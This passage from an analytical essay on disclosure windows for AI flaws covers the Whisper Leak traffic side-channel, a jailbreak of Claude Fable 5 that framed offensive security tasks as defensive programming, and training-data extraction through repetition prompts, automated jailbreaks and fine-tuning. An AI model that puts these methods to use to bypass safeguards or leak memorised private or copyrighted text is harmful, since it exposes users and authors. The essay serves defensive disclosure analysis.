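That projection is much weaker evidence than the scores. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,300 unrelated questions. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,300 tries could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 13 in 10,000, and would then produce more than 60 false alarms for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or caution that they are extrapolating. But their classifiers improved with more training data, and a government could collect much more than they did and watch the same person over many conversations.

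### Five months from report to publication

The work began in January 2025, Bar Or said in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025), and the researchers started notifying vendors in June. McDonald and Bar Or write that they told 28 providers, but 28 is probably the number of models, since the results cover only 11 hosting companies. Microsoft announced the findings on 7 November. McDonald and Bar Or give only the months of the reports and fixes, so the intervals below are ranges.

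| Vendor | Mitigation deployed | Days after the report | Days before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | 32–91 | 68–98 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 32–91 | 68–98 |
| Mistral | September 2025 | 63–121 | 38–67 |
| Microsoft, for models hosted on Azure | October 2025 | 93–152 | 7–37 |

Other providers declined to fix the flaw for various reasons, and several others never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. McDonald and Bar Or do not specify the reasons or name the providers in either group.

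Microsoft, whose own researchers found the flaw, was the slowest of the four and would have missed a 90-day deadline. Compatibility may have been the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that an extra field in the stream departs from the standard format that other companies' software expects, and can cause problems in products already in use. The code was probably not the obstacle, since McDonald called padding "extremely easy to add" in the podcast.

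A firm 90-day deadline would have fallen between 30 August and 28 September. OpenAI and xAI would almost certainly have been ready by then and Mistral might have been, but Azure would not have been. Waiting until November therefore protected Azure's users, but left users of services that never fixed the flaw without a warning for another 40 to 69 days. The delay was probably reasonable, because vendors were using the time to deploy mitigations.

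OpenAI's new padding was already visible in the public code of its client library when McDonald and Bar Or consulted it on 12 September, eight weeks before the announcement. Anyone who knew the 2024 work could have guessed what the padding was for. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that attackers had used Whisper Leak. But the lack of reports is not very reassuring, because an eavesdropper only has to record traffic, which neither the user nor the vendor would notice.

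### Nothing for users to install

Users of a hosted chatbot have no update to install, so a patch adoption period does not protect them. Once Azure had padded its streams, its customers received padded answers automatically. If the researchers had then waited 45 days, as Anthropic generally does after a patch, they would have published between 15 November and 15 December without making Azure's customers any safer.

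The vendor may still need a few days to roll the change out to all its servers, and the reporter should check that it works. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes such a check on Azure. Both steps are reasons to delay disclosure, but only until they are finished, regardless of how long the adoption period is.

Publication can also help users directly, because they can take precautions against a flaw only once they know about it. Microsoft advised people worried about the attack to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, switch to providers with a mitigation, or use models that do not stream their responses.

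An adoption period also cannot protect old conversations. Bar Or warned that someone could already be recording traffic to train a classifier and analyse it later. Padding introduced in October does not protect a question asked in July, and the recording will be just as useful to an eavesdropper after another 45 days. The damage depends on how soon the vendor starts padding.

### When the vendor's fix does not reach the user

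The argument depends on the vendor controlling the whole connection to the user, which it often doesn't. Whisper Leak comes from how a service streams its answers rather than from the model's weights, so each company that runs a model has to fix its own service. The classifiers scored 99.9% against DeepSeek's R1 model on Microsoft's servers and 99.4% against R1 on DeepSeek's. Microsoft's padding protected only the people using R1 through Microsoft.

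Products built on another company's API can have a similar problem if they receive a well-protected stream from the API and then send the answer to their own users one token at a time, with no padding. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying chatbots and APIs and found full defences in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI and Google host themselves. When they built a chatbot on OpenAI's API, their classifier picked the right topic from ten medical ones 92% of the time and from ten legal ones 89% of the time. Their method for reconstructing whole conversations recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each.

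OpenAI now pads its API streams too. The documentation for its Java library, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, describes padding as on by default and lets customers who trust the network turn it off to save bandwidth. Padding protects the link between OpenAI and the company that built the product, but not necessarily the link between that company and its users.

An adoption period could be useful here because the company running the product has something to change, but it has to know that. If OpenAI pads its API and everyone then keeps quiet for 45 days, a small company with an unpadded chatbot will probably do nothing in that time. An early notice without technical details, like the ones Project Zero introduced for downstream companies, would make the period more useful. Even then, many of these companies would need help from the makers of their web frameworks, since Zhang and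 colleagues found that popular frameworks did not support padding.

An adoption period cannot start until a vendor has fixed the flaw, and a longer disclosure window helps only if the vendor intends to use it to work on a fix. By November the researchers had no reason to expect this of the providers that had refused or stayed silent.

It is less clear that Microsoft handled the details well. It published its data-collection code and its trained classifiers while some services were still exposed. An attacker would probably still have to train a separate classifier for each chatbot, and McDonald said collecting the data for one had taken about a week on a virtual machine. The published code makes this work easier. Users of the exposed services could not find out from the paper which providers had refused. Naming them would have helped users choose a safer service and given attackers little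 new information, since anyone with an account can inspect the traffic and look for padding.

### How much protection padding gives

All four vendors deployed mitigations rather than root-cause fixes. McDonald and Bar Or collected new traffic from GPT-4o mini on Azure, with and without padding, and found that padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. They also simulated two alternatives on OpenAI's version of the model. Sending tokens in groups of five reduced the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding dummy packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled traffic.

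These reductions are small, yet Microsoft considers the attack on Azure "no longer a practical risk". That may be right. Even without padding, the best classifier in the main study was projected to do poorly on rare topics, despite scoring 93.4% against the same Azure model. If it caught one target conversation in ten, only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct. A score in the low nineties can therefore be of little use to someone searching ordinary traffic. But McDonald and Bar Or published no such projection for padded traffic, and they add that better attacks could change their assessment.

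More recent work suggests that padding alone still lets an eavesdropper learn a good deal. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded groups of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task, then removed all information about packet and message sizes, leaving mainly timing and message order. A classifier still identified the task 54% or 59% of the time, depending on how the agents coordinated, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers ran open models on their own servers, so they did not test the vendors' 2025 mitigations.

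A vendor could remove much more of the signal by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, which uses more bandwidth and slows the answer down, or by not streaming at all. Bar Or recommends not streaming when nobody is waiting for a reply, such as when a model is indexing files, but chatbot vendors are unlikely to give up streaming. McDonald advises them to combine padding with sending tokens in groups of about ten, which he thinks users would hardly notice.

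The researchers might never have published if they had waited for a complete fix. An adoption period would not have helped with the remaining leak, since users cannot install a defence the vendor has not built. Any extra time would be better spent rerunning the attack on the padded service and publishing the remaining detection rate, so that users can judge whether to trust the service with a sensitive question.

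## Retraining a filter for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier, which took at most 18 days. Nobody could use the model during that time because Anthropic had taken it offline in response to a US government order.

### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep that ability from the public.

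By 11 June, Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards by presenting security work it would normally refuse as routine defensive programming. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* says Amazon also raised its concerns with senior Trump administration officials that Thursday.

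On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those inside the United States, access to either model without a licence. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., Fortune (2026) reports.

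Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials and Amazon and trained the new classifier. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned with the new classifier on 1 July.

Anthropic gives no dates for the training, but it may have taken much less than the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal, which also included negotiations and government testing. Even the 22 days from the model's release to its return are less than a quarter of a 90-day disclosure window.

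### Disagreement about the flaw

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and most of the public technical detail comes from her and Anthropic. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

On 12 June, Anthropic said it had seen the technique used to identify a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

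Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, largely agrees. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They also had to do several steps by hand. She argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because people repairing their own software make the same requests.

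The administration described the problem as much more serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason for the order, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

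In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments, but S&P Global (2026) reports no findings from them.

The news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China, but reports differ on what they suspected it of doing. Financial Express describes the suspicion as use of the same jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware describes it as access to Mythos. This matters because using the jailbreak would be active exploitation, for which several disclosure policies cut the window to about a week. It is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

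Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained is fairly convincing, since Moussouris read the same report and the officials gave no technical details to contradict it. It is less clear how much more the technique could have obtained. Known and planted bugs are useful for testing a filter because the researchers already know the right answers, but they do not show how hard a vulnerability Fable 5 could have found with the same technique in unfamiliar code.

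### Retraining the classifier

Anthropic already screened requests to Fable 5 and its answers for dangerous cybersecurity tasks. It then trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic does not report any change to the main model's weights.

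The new classifier is therefore a mitigation, since the model can still find the vulnerabilities. Anthropic wants the model to keep that ability because Mythos 5 runs on the same model, and Mythos 5 users need the ability for defence. A root-cause fix in the weights would have made both products worse at legitimate security work.

Before the jailbreak, Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. The mildest jailbreaks only get requests in this margin past the classifiers, and the answers are unlikely to do much harm. More serious ones unlock a specific harmful task, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the mildest group, but still trained a classifier to block it.

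Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied them, so the figure is hard to assess. The claim also does not cover other ways of disguising the same work.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the government researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Because that endorsement also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past, it does not show how much the new classifier improved them.

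The new classifier also wrongly flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no rate, but even a low one could affect many people because few users are attackers. Suppose one programming request in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for every hostile one.

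Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so these errors disrupt users less than outright refusals would, though a user who chose Fable 5 for a difficult bug may notice the difference. Anthropic also knowingly accepted many wrongly blocked biology questions in the near term because misuse could be catastrophic. It promised to make the cybersecurity classifier more precise over the following weeks.

Moussouris saw the extra blocking as confirmation of her warning. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She was right that the blocking would hurt defenders, but without a published error rate it is hard to tell how much. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour now looks too strong if it meant that nobody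 could block it, but has held up better if it meant that nobody could do so without hurting defenders.

### Quick filters and long-term repairs

The June repair is relevant to a dispute about fixing jailbreaks. Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programmes because it considers fixing them long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave say a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them.

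Retraining a classifier this way requires both variations on the reported inputs and harmless requests that look similar. Without the harmless examples, the classifier may learn to block everything on the same subject.

Anthropic's repair supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim about speed. It is weaker evidence that a few examples are enough to block a whole class, because Anthropic reports results only for the technique that Amazon found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also give no figures for the methods they have in mind.

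Google's argument is stronger if it means making the model itself resistant. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and expects people to keep finding them in Fable 5. It relies on several layers of defence, including training the model to refuse and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards. It also requires that customer data for Fable be kept for 30 days, partly to study and respond to jailbreaks.

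But the need for long-term work is a poor reason not to have a reporting channel, because a classifier team can immediately use a report that explains the jailbreak method. Google directs people to feedback tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One lets users mark an answer as unsafe, and the other is a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither guarantees a response or has a place to describe how the jailbreak works. Google could provide a channel for urgent reports while continuing work on more robust models.

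A vendor could then have one deadline for a tested filter and a separate plan for improving the model. The June case suggests that a few weeks can be enough to produce the filter, at least when the vendor has a full report and a strong reason to hurry. It offers little evidence about a company with fewer staff, or about a technique that a classifier cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

### Rating a jailbreak that has no quick fix

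Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious Amazon's finding was. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts |
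| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works for a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. The five levels run from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the provisional level at their discretion but cannot lower it.

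One reason to raise a jailbreak's severity rating is that it has no near-term mitigation because it "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". This could discourage vendors from exaggerating how hard a repair is, since a vendor that asks for a year to retrain its model also gives assessors a reason to rate the jailbreak as more severe. But the incentive is weak if the vendor does the rating, and the draft leaves the increase optional.

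The provision is also hard to apply to the case that prompted the scale. If other models could do everything Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. But Moussouris thought the finding relied on an ability that Anthropic could not remove without harming defenders, and the draft gives a higher rating to jailbreaks much like this. The draft should state that a difficult repair raises the level only if the jailbreak gives attackers something they did not already have.

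Sacks would probably reject a rating of zero. He argued that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He and Anthropic disagree partly because Anthropic looked at what the researchers had actually obtained, while Sacks was concerned about the abilities the guardrail restricted. A useful assessment would test the technique on harder tasks before scoring its capability gain.

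### How severity should affect the window

The draft does not set disclosure windows. Anthropic has separately promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but it sets no deadline for finishing the work. It is also creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

More severe flaws in ordinary software often get a shorter disclosure window. Anthropic's planned 30-day limit for serious flaws in other companies' products follows this approach. A shorter window makes sense if the vendor can fix the flaw sooner by moving engineers from other work. But when no near-term mitigation exists, it mainly gives attackers the technique sooner.

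Keeping everything secret for longer is also a poor answer, because someone else may rediscover the vulnerability. When a vulnerability has a higher rating, the reporter or vendor should warn governments and other affected developers sooner. A general public notice should also come sooner, as long as it does not reveal the method. The working technique should stay secret for longer, with regular reviews by someone other than the vendor.

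The discoverability axis is another reason for regular reviews. Publishing a secret jailbreak raises its score on that axis from zero to the maximum, so a vendor can truthfully say that publication would make the problem more severe. But the score should also rise if someone else finds the technique, and the vendor may not know when that happens.

Capability gain can also fall over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that helped a model discover the flaw would have given attackers a large capability gain. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. If she is right, some secrets will lose much of their value to attackers before a long retraining effort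 ends, and reviewers could release the details at that point.

Each review should therefore record the provisional level, any increase and the reason for it. Otherwise, a CJS-3 rating could mean either that a jailbreak is very harmful or that a moderately harmful one is difficult to fix. Those cases may need different disclosure dates.

### Taking the model offline

The vendor of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak by switching the model off before it has a fix. Anthropic did this less than five hours after receiving the order. Suspension works even if nobody understands the flaw, and it blocks variations of the technique that a new filter might miss.

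Suspending a model also makes early disclosure less dangerous. Moussouris described Amazon's technique publicly while Fable 5 was offline, so her readers could not try it on that model. Fable 5 had the new filter when it returned. If a repair is slow, a reporter could publish on the usual date without exposing the suspended model, although other models might have the same weakness.

Who benefits from suspending a model depends on the flaw. When a chatbot leaks its users' conversations, switching it off protects the same people who lose the service. A cybersecurity jailbreak mainly endangers people whose software someone might attack, but it is the model's users who lose access. In this case, those users included hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*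 (2026) notes that the order also covered foreign-born staff at Anthropic who needed the models for their work.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Their case is strong if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, because the suspension would then have protected few people, but it is weaker if the technique could have unlocked much more than the researchers tested.

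Anthropic might have been able to deal with the jailbreak by sending every programming request to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, while keeping Fable 5 available for other work. This would have been a serious loss only for programmers. But it would not have solved Anthropic's legal problem once the order arrived, because the order restricted who could use the models rather than what they could do with them.

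The order also left the conditions for ending the suspension unclear. Reuters reports that the Commerce Department had never used this power under a 2018 export-control law, and that experts questioned whether it covered models people use remotely. Kessler said the letter had not needed the interagency process that applies to licences. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that when the controls ended, it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials.

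Under the settlement that included the classifier, Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Governments that use suspension as a remedy should state in advance what would end it. They could require the vendor to block the reported technique and a set of variations at a specified rate, and have an independent tester check the result. Without such a standard, a vendor cannot tell whether a few weeks of classifier training will be enough to restore the service. It may also hesitate to share its next jailbreak report with the government. Anthropic has now promised to share reports of significant jailbreaks.

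## Memorised training text, a flaw stored in the model's weights

Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to keep the ability that its new classifier blocked, but nobody needs a chatbot to keep memorised training text. Language models have stored text such as a stranger's email signature and most of a Harry Potter novel, and vendors have no proven way to remove it from a finished model. In 2023 and 2025, researchers extracted training text from commercial models, gave the vendors about 90 days' notice and then published. The vendors could block particular requests in that time, but the text was still in the weights.

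### How a model comes to store text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. After each prediction, training adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. If the same passage appears often enough, the model can learn to predict every word of it, which amounts to storing a copy. Larger models memorise more, as do models trained several times on the same data.

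Models do not memorise most of their training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) cites earlier findings that many models can reproduce roughly 1% of their training data when given the preceding 50 or so tokens. But 1% of a dataset that covers much of the public web is still a great deal of text.

An output filter blocks answers that match the text it is meant to protect, but this is only a mitigation because the text stays in the model's weights. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' blog post about their study, names two underlying vulnerabilities: the model has memorised the text, and someone can make the model depart from its usual behaviour.

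### ChatGPT in 2023

On 11 July 2023, one of the researchers noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly when a prompt involved a lot of repetition. By 31 July, the team had found that long stretches of the output matched a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it 90 days later, on 28 November.

Before this, ChatGPT had looked unusually safe. OpenAI had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant, and when the researchers used older extraction methods, only 0.02% of its output was copied from training data. Repetition made the model stop responding like an assistant and produce text that resembled ordinary web pages, some of it word for word from the training data. Copying rose about 150-fold.

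Nasr and colleagues checked the output against nine terabytes of public text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

They estimated that ChatGPT had memorised about a gigabyte of text, but this figure is much less certain. A standard statistical method, which uses how often passages repeat in a sample to predict how many remain unseen, gave a lower bound of 1.5 million 50-token sequences. To reach the gigabyte estimate, they assumed that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at roughly the same rate as GPT-Neo, a small open model they had sampled far more heavily.

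OpenAI's visible response was to filter requests. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when the outlet tried the attack around the time of publication. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reports that, within days, such requests brought up a warning that they might break OpenAI's rules. The protection was apparently incomplete, since The Decoder tried a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud for *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* and seems to have found it still vulnerable.

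The filter was also too narrow. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, describe how their security team at the file-storage company Dropbox got past it with a slightly different kind of repetition on 8 January, 41 days after Nasr and colleagues' paper came out. The team extracted memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Nasr and colleagues had believed their attack worked on only one commercial model.

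Dropbox reported this on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication. By 29 January, an updated filter blocked the new variation. Dropbox published on 19 March with OpenAI's agreement, 35 days before the requested period ended. OpenAI could probably have found this gap during the first 90 days if it had tested variations of the reported attack.

### Whole books from four companies' models

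In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models would still reproduce long copyrighted works after two more years of safety training and filtering. They ran the tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025 on one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, using thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States.

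The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers used an automated jailbreak that sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one works. Once a model's continuation matched the book closely enough, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

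They measured the share of the book's words that appear in the output, in order, in near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. This strict measure excludes close paraphrase and short coincidental matches. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and as expected none of the models could continue it. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

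| Model | Share of the book extracted | Jailbreak attempts needed | Longest block, in words | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers chose different settings for each one and mostly report their best single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers extracted more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the model's low score partly reflects its refusals. Harry Potter is also not typical, because most of the experiments extracted 10% of a book or less. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books, including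 George Orwell's *1984*.

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and said they would wait 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. Ahmed and colleagues mention no reply from xAI. On 29 November, they noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product, but they do not attribute this to their report, and vendors routinely withdraw older models. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the window closed on 9 December. The paper, published in January, does not name those systems.

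### Filters and refusals

An output filter is the quickest remedy for memorised books, because a vendor can compare answers with the text of known books. Google already does something like this. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response that named the book it had begun to recite. The filter lowered some of the paper's extraction scores, but Ahmed and colleagues had found ways to avoid it and still extracted three-quarters of a novel.

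Such a filter suits bestsellers better than personal data. Google can obtain a copy of *The Hunger Games*, but no vendor has a list of every private phone number in its training data. A person would have to discover that a model held their details and then ask the vendor to block them, which means giving the vendor the details again. Filters on names are cruder. Willison (2024) noted in December that ChatGPT stopped with an error rather than produce certain people's names. Several of those people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. OpenAI's API was unaffected, so other companies' products built on it could still print the names.

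A vendor can instead train the model to refuse. This might take days or weeks including tests, but there is strong evidence that it leaves the text in the weights. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it, it completed only 3.5% of them. A related model with different fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that follows the main one, completed 75% of the same passages. Both models had evidently memorised the text during the main training, and ChatGPT's fine-tuning mostly hid it.

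Liu and colleagues showed how easily fine-tuning can bring out hidden memorised text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels brought out text by more than 30 unrelated authors. In a test on one novel, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright books worked about as well, so a vendor can't prevent this just by rejecting copyrighted fine-tuning data.

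The 85–90% figure needs some care because Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each excerpt and counted any run of five or more matching words, after removing phrases already in the summary. In the tests on unrelated authors, about 77% of the matched words were in runs shorter than ten words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But coincidence can't explain the results, since GPT-4o averaged only 7% on the same measure before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model's runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

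Their clearest evidence about refusals comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after it trained the model to follow instructions. Coverage was 92% in the earlier version, fell to 10.5–24.5% after instruction training, and rose to 49.7–80.3% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Murakami.

Memorised text is also hard to block by filtering requests, because a request for one passage can produce another. About 40% of the runs longer than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced came from a different part of the book than the one the researchers had asked for. One excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries.

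### Removing duplicates and unlearning

Since repetition helps a model memorise, developers can remove duplicates from the data before training. This can't repair an existing model, so the fix has to wait for the next one, which usually takes months to build. Nasr and colleagues also found little benefit when they compared versions of Pythia, a family of open models, trained with and without duplicates. Removing duplicates reduced the estimated amount of extractable text by 5% in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and by almost nothing in one with 6.9 billion. They blame the coarse method used to find duplicates, so a finer one might work better.

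More recent evidence suggests that duplicates are hard to find because they often differ in capitals and punctuation. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the passages they had extracted. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the researchers ignored those differences. A tool that removes only identical copies would miss many of these variants. Leaving a book out of the training data would work better, if the developer could find every copy and quotation of it.

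Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain text, while keeping its performance on everything else. *FAME* (2025), which presents a test set for unlearning, cites a finding that these methods can need over 100,000 times less computing than retraining from scratch. At that ratio, if the original training took 100 days, unlearning would take about a minute and a half on the same computers. Most of the time would go to checking what the model had forgotten and what else had got worse.

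In checks so far, unlearning has been incomplete. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which assesses models under EU copyright law, found that unlearning made a model's stories less similar to the originals but did not return the model to its baseline. The model may have changed how it told the stories while retaining parts of them. It also became less likely to present recognisable fragments as quotations with commentary, which the law sometimes allows. The study concludes that unlearning reduces the risk of infringement but does not guarantee compliance.

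Fine-tuning can also bring back text that a model was made to unlearn. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on generic descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage even though the new data did not contain it. The paper proposes a method that consistently suppressed this effect in its own tests, but a developer would still need to try other kinds of fine-tuning before concluding that the passage was gone.

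Unlearning may be good enough for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune, because an attacker has fewer ways to revive the text. It is a weaker remedy where the vendor sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI and Google did for the models Liu and colleagues tested. Like output filters, unlearning requires the developer to know which text to target, so it is more practical for a list of novels than for personal details scattered across the web.

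### When a newer model counts as the fix

Of these remedies, only retiring the model is certain to put its stored text out of reach, provided the vendor cuts off all access to the model. A vendor can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but customers who have built products on it need time to switch to another model. The vendor of an open-weight model can't retire copies that people have already downloaded.

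Ending all access to a model is harder than removing it from a chat product. Ahmed and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet disappear from the chat product, but they had tested it through Anthropic's API and do not report whether it was still available there. The apparent gap on Azure in 2023 also suggests that a vendor should check its cloud partners before declaring a model retired or protected.

Old versions matter more for memorised text than for ordinary software flaws. Someone who keeps using an outdated browser mostly endangers themselves, but an attacker seeking memorised text can choose which model version to query, and the harm falls on a person or author who may never have used the product. An old model remains just as useful to the attacker when only a few customers still use it, so releasing a replacement should not count as a fix while the old version is on sale.

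The new model may have the same flaw anyway. Dropbox extracted training text from both GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4. Liu and colleagues found that models from three different companies had memorised much the same parts of the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between their scores for each book. If competitors' models overlap this much, a vendor's next model will probably overlap with its last one unless the training data has changed substantially.

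A vendor that wants credit for a replacement model should test it with the passages researchers extracted from the old one. It should test the version from before any training to refuse, since the finished chatbot can fail to reproduce text that is still stored in its weights. Outsiders usually can't run this test, because vendors seldom release that earlier version of a commercial model. An independent tester with access to it could confirm the result without the vendor publishing the weights.

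### Publishing while the text is still there

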